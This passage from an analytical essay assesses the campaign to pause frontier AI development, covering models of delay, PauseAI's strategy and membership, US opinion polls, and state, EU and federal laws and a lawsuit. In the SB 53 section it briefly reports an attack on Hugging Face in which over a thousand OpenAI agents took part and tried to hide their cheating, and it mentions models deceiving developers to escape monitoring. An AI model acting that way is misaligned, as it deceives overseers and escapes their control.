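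Few campaigners would accept a 15 percent chance of extinction. It is acceptable in the model because, as Bostrom makes clear, the model counts only the interests of people alive today. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he suggests that for civilisation as a whole, the relevant downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys it first, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He puts that chance at roughly 0.1 percent a year.

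If that figure replaces *m*₀ in Bostrom's formula, and safe superintelligence would remove those other dangers completely, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. The wait when the risk starts at 50 percent grows from nine years to almost forty. The answer therefore depends more on whose lives count than on most of the technical disputes. Carlsmith concludes only that a delay of a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, would probably be worthwhile, partly because safety research will not keep reducing the risk at the same rate for decades.

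In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models alone do not support any particular policy. But they do show that delay has value only if people use it to reduce the danger, which campaigners can overlook. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would continue a pause until safety was practically certain, no matter how slowly research was advancing or what other dangers were growing in the meantime.

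Hardware and ideas might also accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. In 2023 Belrose calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Developers could then use all of that improvement at once, leaving little time to find and correct mistakes.

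The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Alexander gave this build-up as a reason to reject even a six-month pause, but at Belrose's rate chips improve by only about 15 percent in six months. Better training methods and stockpiled chips would add to that. The objection is serious for a decade-long pause. PauseAI answers it by proposing to halt relevant work on hardware and algorithms as well, though it admits that software is harder to police. Carlsmith prefers a scheme that avoids a single restart. Regulators would approve each new level of capability once developers had shown that they could handle it safely, so the accumulated gains would be released in stages.

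### Whether a real pause would provide the time

An ideal pause would bind every country and end at the right moment, but Belrose's sharpest criticism was of the kind governments might actually adopt. If only some Western countries stopped, the least cautious researchers could work for laboratories elsewhere, and other governments would invest more to overtake the countries that had paused. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) raised a related worry about temporary bans on large training runs that did not restrict work on algorithms or hardware. When such a ban ended, perhaps because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf", progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense.

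PauseAI replies that under its open-ended treaty, careless developers who caught up still could not build anything dangerous. It proposes enforcing the treaty by tracking chip sales and by using economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action against countries that broke it. This reply works only if the pause holds until someone learns to build AI safely. PauseAI concedes that a national pause, or an international one without proper enforcement, might be worse than none, which means the movement could win a pause in law and end up further from its aim.

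Whether countries would keep such a treaty depends partly on what they expect of one another. PauseAI describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Carlsmith disagrees, and gives an example in which a country that races and wins faces a 50 percent chance of extinction, a country that lets its rival win faces 60 percent, and both face 10 percent if neither races. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the country's risk from 10 percent to 50 percent, so most governments should prefer to hold back as well.

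If those numbers are right, a treaty would need to reassure countries more than force them. But this reasoning doesn't hold for any government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because it sees no harm in racing. So this hope for a treaty depends on persuading governments that the danger is real, and persuasion is much of the movement's daily work.

Cheating would become easier with time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers need chips for their experiments, although AI that did research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that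 a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

Critics also fear the opposite, that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett argued this in the 2023 debate. Some pauses in other fields have become permanent, while others have ended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its older nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, and by 2023 it had closed every reactor in the country. But biologists who stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974 agreed on safety rules the next year and resumed.

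PauseAI says the pause would end once developers could build provably safe AI. But no one today knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so the pause could become permanent. A standard that regulators could apply in practice would make that less likely, though it would also allow some risk.

Belrose argues that a global pause probably cannot work, and that if it could, the power needed to enforce it might lead to permanent worldwide tyranny. Because the second claim is conditional, Belrose can consistently object both that a pause would collapse and that it would last forever. Alexander finds the tyranny far-fetched, since international treaties usually fail because countries do not sign or obey them. Carlsmith takes the concern more seriously. Inspectors can look for data centres, but making sure that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would take surveillance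 that he finds frightening in itself.

The biggest change since 2023 is in who is willing to discuss slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believes the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. Before the Hugging Face attack, Zvi would have opposed forcing laboratories to slow down immediately, because he thought the available tools were poor and it was too soon.

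These statements make an agreement more plausible than it looked in 2023, but they do not create one. A company can sincerely favour a global pause and keep training until its rivals sign. The proposed delays have also become longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. That is a delay of about fourteen years, much longer than the few years Carlsmith thinks countries could probably enforce.

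The case for a pause is therefore strongest for an international halt of several years, with inspections and a realistic standard for restarting. It is much weaker for a halt in only one country or one with a fixed length of six months.

### Effective and beneficial

A movement is effective if it changes events in the way it wants, and beneficial if that change makes the world better. The German campaign against nuclear power was one of the most effective protest movements in modern Europe. Someone who worries more about climate change than about reactor accidents can agree that the campaign was effective and still regret its success.

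The same could happen with AI. Suppose governments agree on a ten-year pause largely because of public pressure. A person who thinks advanced AI was never likely to cause a catastrophe would have to admit that the movement had succeeded in getting the pause it demanded, but might consider the result a tragedy. If superintelligence could have prevented even a tenth of the deaths that now occur each year, about six million people would have died preventable deaths in every year of delay.

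Someone who believes in the danger might also regret the pause, if it had mainly helped a less careful country take the lead. They would be objecting that the pause failed by the movement's own aim, whereas someone who never believed in the danger rejects that aim as a reason to pause.

People who regret a movement's success can provide useful evidence of it. If an AI company complained that campaigners had delayed it by two years, that would be better evidence of their influence than the same claim in the campaigners' fundraising letter, though a company lobbying against regulation also has reasons to exaggerate. But the complaint would not show whether the delay had made anyone safer.

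## Success as attention, members and public support

Nobody can yet tell whether the movement has helped to prevent a catastrophe, so campaigners and their donors look for earlier signs of progress. One intermediate test of success is whether a movement is gaining what it thinks it needs to win.

To apply this test, an observer has to separate outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a campaign produces, such as marches, emails and new members, while outcomes are changes in the opinions or actions of people outside it, such as voters and legislators. Campaigns can easily count their outputs and have every reason to report them, but even thousands of emails may have no effect on how legislators vote.

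### PauseAI's five conditions

In 2026 PauseAI listed five conditions that it thinks a pause requires. It says its own work mainly supplies the first, third and fifth, and that policy organisations and experts mostly have to supply the other two. The evidence in the last column is a suggestion and does not come from PauseAI.

| Condition | Main supplier | Evidence that it is growing |
|---|---|---|
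| A public mandate visible enough to make signing a treaty politically rewarding | PauseAI | Voters reward or punish politicians over AI |
| Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations | Scientists, officials and company leaders endorse a pause |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | PauseAI | Governments propose or join treaty talks |
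| A technical and legal framework ready for use | Experts and policy organisations | Draft treaties and working methods of inspection exist |
| The capacity to turn a triggering event into political action | PauseAI | Large numbers of people act within days of an event |

The first condition matters most to PauseAI's case for itself. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that many politicians already half believe the argument and only need a reason to act, which letters from constituents could give them. That is plausible, but one conversation is weak evidence for it, and asking campaigners for more public support can also be a polite way to turn them down.

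The third condition looks hardest for PauseAI to meet. The United States and China lead frontier AI, but PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and PauseAI itself had no organised presence in Asia by mid-2026. For the fifth condition, the group had built a rapid-response system and used it once, after Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Volunteers said the resulting broadcast helped them explain the news to people they knew, which is useful but far short of political action.

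### Money, members and marches

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, which is less than a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's endowment in 2021. By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer. It estimated that its whole community included thousands of supporters and volunteers. Far fewer were paying members. The French group, the first to support itself financially, had just over a hundred. At that point PauseAI had only enough money to operate until October.

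About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest march, which went from OpenAI's London offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta in February 2026. PauseAI calls it the largest AI safety protest up to that time. But it organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does, and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the marchers came with PauseAI.

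PauseAI's email campaigns were larger. Before an international AI summit in India, twelve of its national groups got supporters to send thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. A later campaign about jobs produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails in France. PauseAI could not count participation before it introduced its emailing tool, so these figures can't be compared with its earlier efforts.

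PauseAI was two years and nine months old when it marched in London, and other movements had grown much faster by that age. The Townsend pension movement claimed about two million members within two years of its start in 1934. The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, a close parallel because it also asked for a halt, began in 1980 and helped bring between 700,000 and a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. Greta Thunberg started her school strike for the climate alone in August 2018, and by the organisers' count more than a million pupils joined a strike seven months later.

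The comparison is a little unfair. Those campaigns could draw on existing peace groups or decades of environmental organising, and people remember them because they grew. Most movements are small at three years old, and most of those stay small. The figures show that PauseAI was not a mass movement, but it may not have been unusually weak for its age and budget.

Its British group also reports that attendance at its protests has been doubling very roughly every seven months, an estimate based on only a few protests. If the trend continued from 300 people, a British march would reach a million in late 2032, and many campaigners think that would be too late. The group hopes for a march of that size, but its scenario depends on a serious AI accident that frightens millions of people and breaks the trend.

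### The signals politicians notice

In *Social Movements, 1768–2004*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress the authorities by displaying four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Protesters show worthiness by coming across as respectable people with a serious case, for instance by behaving soberly or having clergy in the front row. Shared slogans and matching banners signal unity. Numbers are the headcount at a march or the signatures on a petition. Protesters show commitment by making sacrifices to take part, such as marching in bad weather or risking arrest.

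PauseAI does best on worthiness. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke at its Brussels conference, and eight members of the European Parliament attended. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. In Germany, 152 professors signed a statement calling for red lines, meaning things no AI system should be allowed to do. These are good results for a group with so little money.

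The movement is only partly united. Having the demand in its name helps, but people joined the London march for different reasons. PauseAI says that people who had come because of present harms moved towards supporting a pause at the assembly that closed the march.

PauseAI's emailing tool increases the number of messages politicians receive but makes each one weaker evidence of its sender's commitment. A supporter can use it to send a personalised message in under a minute. Yet PauseAI itself argues that politicians judge letters by effort as well as number, because someone who takes the trouble to write may also remember the issue at the next election. Politicians would probably give more weight to a hundred constituents who each asked for a meeting than to a thousand who used the tool, and their staff may discount the emails once they recognise where they come from.

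### What Americans tell pollsters

Public opinion is much more favourable to the movement than its membership suggests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar majority in February, with 63 percent answering too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 16 percent unsure.

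People who say AI is developing too fast may want to slow it rather than stop it. The best evidence on this distinction comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The first option is close to PauseAI's demand but easier to satisfy, because a company can evaluate a system's safety without proving that it is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly summarized its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

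Polls by campaign groups find higher support. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 82 percent of likely voters agreed that companies should hold off on building AI smarter than people until they have shown that they can control it. Both groups want stricter rules, but question wording explains the higher figures better than bias does. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they have no milder alternative, whereas Quinnipiac made them choose between alternatives. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans would accept a pause, but fewer than a third prefer it to a slowdown.

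Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73 percent said very or somewhat. This wording makes it easy to express concern, because "could potentially" covers remote possibilities and "how concerned" assumes some concern. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were, "if at all", about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race, and only 43 percent gave one of the top two answers. The three years between the polls explain part of the gap. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 only 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, so even the figure for liberals was below Quinnipiac's 73 percent for all respondents.

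Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples to check whether question wording could explain the public's negative view of AI. More people were negative than positive in every survey, though the size of the gap varied with the answer options. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37 percent did, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. Roser excluded polls of people who volunteer for online panels because these polls can be badly biased. YouGov uses such a panel, so its trends are more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

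The evidence above is about the United States, but a treaty needs other countries too. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 percent of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In a 2025 poll by the communications firm Edelman, 87 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. People can trust today's products and still fear superintelligence, but PauseAI has little evidence in these figures to show a government that asks whether other countries want a pause.

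### Trends since 2023

By one good measure, public concern about AI has not risen along with the movement's membership, as it should have if the movement were steadily winning people over. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026. The jump came in the year of GPT-4 and the open letter, and which of them caused it is a separate question. But PauseAI began in May 2023, so it did nearly all its organising while the share barely changed.

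Pew's unchanged result could hide stronger feelings, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times. Some other questions show a change. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In March and September 2026, Quinnipiac asked a similar question about people's daily lives and found almost no change. The share expecting more harm was 55 percent and then 53 percent, despite warnings about rogue AI agents before the second poll.

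The clearest change since 2023 is a wider political divide. In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points, while the share of conservatives fell by one. On the speed of AI, YouGov (2026) found little difference between the parties around the start of June, when 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76 and 54 percent. The two pollsters use different methods, so the gap may not have grown that much over the summer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain. Voters often adopt their party leader's position.

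This is a problem for PauseAI's strategy, which relies on staying out of party politics. Governments find it harder to ignore a majority that includes both parties. If concern about AI becomes associated with the left, the movement could gain supporters and still lose votes it needs for a treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate must approve.

### How much voters care

Agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, so it is weaker evidence of support than a donation or an afternoon at a protest, and much weaker than a changed vote. A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate entirely on taxes.

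The available polls suggest that catastrophe is far from people's main worry about technology. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found in March 2026 that 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own.

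More immediate problems have had more effect on politics. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres became an issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. People with these worries may help block a data centre, but their support for a pause could be shallow. A company could win over a voter who fears higher bills by paying for its own power station.

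Voters who want AI to slow down also need a candidate to vote for, and politicians have little to fear from voters who see no difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

Polls can also understate how people would react to a crisis. Participants in a discussion hosted by the magazine The Argument recalled that, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, polls had shown opposition to ending it but not how much doing so would hurt Republicans. One participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared that voters would likewise not give AI much weight until there was a crisis. To track changes in the meantime, pollsters could regularly ask voters to rank AI against issues such as health care and the cost of living.

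### Whether warnings and protests change minds

Warnings about AI seem to raise concern, at least briefly. In three online experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Some saw headlines about catastrophe, others about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate ones. This counters the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. But participants remained much more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments measured what people said after reading a headline, whereas a campaign needs people to remember the warning when they vote.

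For protests, better evidence comes from other movements. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home whatever the local politics, so the researchers could treat it almost as a random experiment. Dry places had larger rallies and, in the 2010 elections, more Republican votes. By their estimate, each additional protester produced more than one additional vote, and members of Congress from those places began to vote more conservatively. These are real political outcomes, but the Tea Party had a major party ready to take up its cause, and the movement to pause AI does not.

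Protest does not always have such effects. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) reviews research finding that sit-ins against segregation increased white Southerners' support for the sit-ins, while the Occupy protests against inequality did not change public opinion. Environmentalists influenced opinion on climate change, but their opponents cancelled out that influence. The nuclear freeze campaign, despite its size, appears to have made people's views less favourable. Sometimes a movement makes an issue seem more important without changing anyone's opinion. This may be what campaigners against AI need most, since many people already agree with them.

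Amenta and Polletta also suggest treating the wording of poll questions as a sign of a movement's influence. By that measure, the movement to pause AI has had some influence, because a university pollster now offers "stop" as one of four answers to a question about AI companies. Almost a third of Americans choose it.

### A majority that stays at home

If most people hold a movement's view but almost nobody joins it, the movement has succeeded by the measure of public opinion and failed by that of membership. The movement to pause AI is close to this case, at least if wanting AI to slow down counts as sharing its view.

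American gun law shows that such a majority can fail to get a bill passed. In early 2013, after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April a bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Few Americans opposed the bill, but many of those who did were organised and chose candidates based on the issue, whereas most of its supporters had other priorities.

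People can also fear something greatly without acting on it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war. Yet no march against nuclear weapons in recent years has been nearly as large as the one in 1982.

A silent majority in favor of a pause reduces the risk for a politician who already wants to act, and a government could rely on it if an accident suddenly made a pause possible. But it gives politicians no reason to fear doing nothing. PauseAI's first condition requires a mandate that politicians can see, so by its own standard the group needs more than good polls.

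The pause movement may not need mass membership to succeed. PauseAI's British group takes the American sugar lobby as one of its models. Most Americans would benefit from cheaper sugar, but few of them think about it, and Congress has protected sugar producers for decades because people whose jobs depend on them call their representatives whenever the subject comes up. The British group imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobbying on AI in the same way, or about fifteen in each parliamentary constituency. Its half of the London march would have supplied about one volunteer for every four constituencies.

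## Success as laws and political action

PauseAI wants its letters and marches to lead to laws, so another way to judge the movement is by what governments have done. A scale that political scientists developed for other movements helps to avoid overrating a friendly meeting or counting every AI safety law as progress towards a pause.

### Six levels of government response

In 1975 the political scientist Paul Schumaker sorted government responses to protest into five levels: access, agenda, policy, output and impact. Twenty years later, as Giugni notes, Paul Burstein and two colleagues added a sixth level for changes in political structures. The examples below apply the scale to a pause.

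| Level | A government reaches it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials agree to hear the movement | A minister meets campaigners |
| Agenda | Officials take up the demand as something to decide | A legislator introduces a bill for a pause, or a committee holds a hearing on one |
| Policy | The government adopts a law or rule that grants the demand | A parliament passes a moratorium on large training runs |
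| Output | Officials carry out and enforce that law | Inspectors stop an illegal training run |
| Impact | The law relieves the problem behind the demand | Catastrophe becomes less likely |
| Structure | Institutions change in a way that alters later decisions too | A permanent agency gains the power to refuse training runs |

To classify a new event, an observer has to identify the demand it answers and then find the highest level for which there is evidence. For example, a law that requires companies to report accidents is a policy response if the demand was for accident reports. If the demand was for a pause, the same law shows at most that the danger is on the agenda. It may still be a policy win, since that term covers any law that moves in the direction the movement wants.

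Governments can skip levels on the scale. For example, a town council may refuse a data centre without having heard of PauseAI. Impact is as hard to score here as when success meant preventing catastrophe, so in practice the scale is most useful up to the output level.

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the research, reports that protest has the most influence while legislators are deciding what to consider. It has less influence over what a bill contains, whether it passes and how officials apply it. A movement that gets a bill introduced therefore can't assume that more protest will get it passed.

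| Event | Level reached by December 2026 | What it requires | Does it restrain training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament, February 2026 | Access, for treaty talks | Nothing | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Output, for safety rules | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Policy, for safety rules | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No |
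| Illinois SB 315, in force from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Policy, for safety rules | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act powers over general-purpose models, since August 2026 | Output, for safety rules | Risk assessment and mitigation, with fines and limits on sale | Indirectly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Agenda, for a pause and a ban | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI | It would, if passed |
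| Lawsuit against AI companies, November 2026 | Access, for a halt | Nothing unless a court rules | It would, if it succeeded |
| Local limits on data centres | Output, for limits on building | Developers must wait or build elsewhere | Indirectly |

The measures that would stop AI training are all proposals, and the safety laws already in force allow it to continue. The European Union comes closest to having a law that would stop it.

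### A hearing in Brussels

The conference at the European Parliament was a clear case of access. PauseAI was asking the EU to start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* records several sympathetic replies. Ondřej Kolář warned that something terrible might happen if nobody regulated the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont said that momentum was building towards a moratorium. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, called loss of control a real threat.

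These statements are more than politeness, but the eight members who attended were about one percent of the Parliament, and speaking at a conference did not commit them to anything. They also could not have granted the request, because the governments of the member states authorise treaty talks, usually after the European Commission recommends them, and the Parliament votes mainly at the end. A parliamentary resolution calling for talks would put the demand on the agenda, and a recommendation from the Commission would be stronger evidence.

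The White House also openly opposes the treaty. At the AI summit in India that month, its adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, answered in Brussels that Europe's data protection law had changed practices worldwide without American participation. That precedent only partly supports his argument, because foreign companies obeyed the law to get European customers, and a company can train a model in Texas without selling anything in Europe.

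### How the state bills shrank

In 2024, California came close to regulating training itself. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to have, before they began training, a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion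 dollars in damage. Under the law, the possible causes include a model escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its published plan, so a written promise to stop training at some danger level would have legal force. But the law sets no minimum standard for what the plan must contain, and the company can rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A pause based on such a promise would be weak because the company could cancel it.

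Legislators narrowed the bill further before it passed by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The new maximum fine is no more than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the narrower definition of an incident matters. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their cheating. Yet the attack caused no known injuries and probably far less than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. Lawyers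 could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack, even though campaigners want governments to hear about such events.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have required audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, though it would not have restricted training. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators secured some additions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version closely follows California's law. It does not require audits or prohibit risky releases.

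Illinois then restored the audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on safety plans and audits follow later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan, pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

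### Who campaigned for these laws

Most of the groups behind the state laws did not ask for a pause. Encode, which began as a youth campaign on AI, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode AI (2025) described the aim as responsible development, under a "trust-but-verify" approach. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

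OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's AI regulation bill, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, contrasted it with a ban, saying that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards instead.

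Such wide support suggests that the law will not cost the leading companies much. It may still be useful, as seat belts were despite being cheap. SB 315 is loosely linked to the pause movement, since it provides a limited form of the independent audits that the 2023 letter requested. But it would be wrong to present the law as a demand that the movement won over the industry's opposition.

The sponsors said publicly that development should continue under supervision. Some backers may privately want a pause and regard these laws as the most they can get, but an observer can't assess private hopes.

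### Europe's stronger powers

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model, restricting its sale or ordering its withdrawal, and fining a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

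The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it intends to sell in Europe will pass a set amount of training computation. This notice can be due before training ends. California requires no such notice. A pause would need this kind of provision because an agency cannot halt a training run that it does not know about. The requirement may therefore matter more to a future pause than some of the better-known rules.

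Still, the Act does not let the Commission order a halt to training. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and a company could keep its strongest model for internal use. Fournes called the Act important but said it was not designed for the existential risk from a race to superintelligence. The threat of losing European customers might make a company more careful about what it trains. An order to withdraw a leading model would show most clearly that the Commission takes these powers seriously.

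### Proposals that would stop training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

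This is much closer to the movement's demands than any of the state laws. The ban goes further than the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* because it sets no conditions for being lifted. But the pause is weaker than the one PauseAI wants, because it would end when the agency was ready to review models, even if nobody yet knew how to control them. What happened next would depend on how strict the agency's rules were.

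The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broader than the name suggests. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as those able to disempower humanity. Some models already on sale arguably meet the first criterion. If they do, the bill would ban products that millions of people use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. Supporters of a ban on future systems might not vote for such a bill.

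The bill has barely reached the agenda. When Sanders announced it, Axios reported that its level of support was unclear, partly because the full text was not yet public. Members of Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year term and pass a few hundred. The current term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. A committee hearing or a Republican co-sponsor would be better evidence of progress than a second announcement.

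On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which Congress has not done. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger.

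Filing a suit is weak evidence of success because anyone who can pay a lawyer and the filing fee can do it. A court has to deal with a properly filed complaint, whereas officials can decline to meet campaigners. The judge's decision on whether to let the case proceed will be the first meaningful test. If it does proceed, the plaintiffs might obtain internal documents that help the movement even if they lose. An order to halt development would be a response at the policy level, and the companies would appeal it.

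### Limits on data centres

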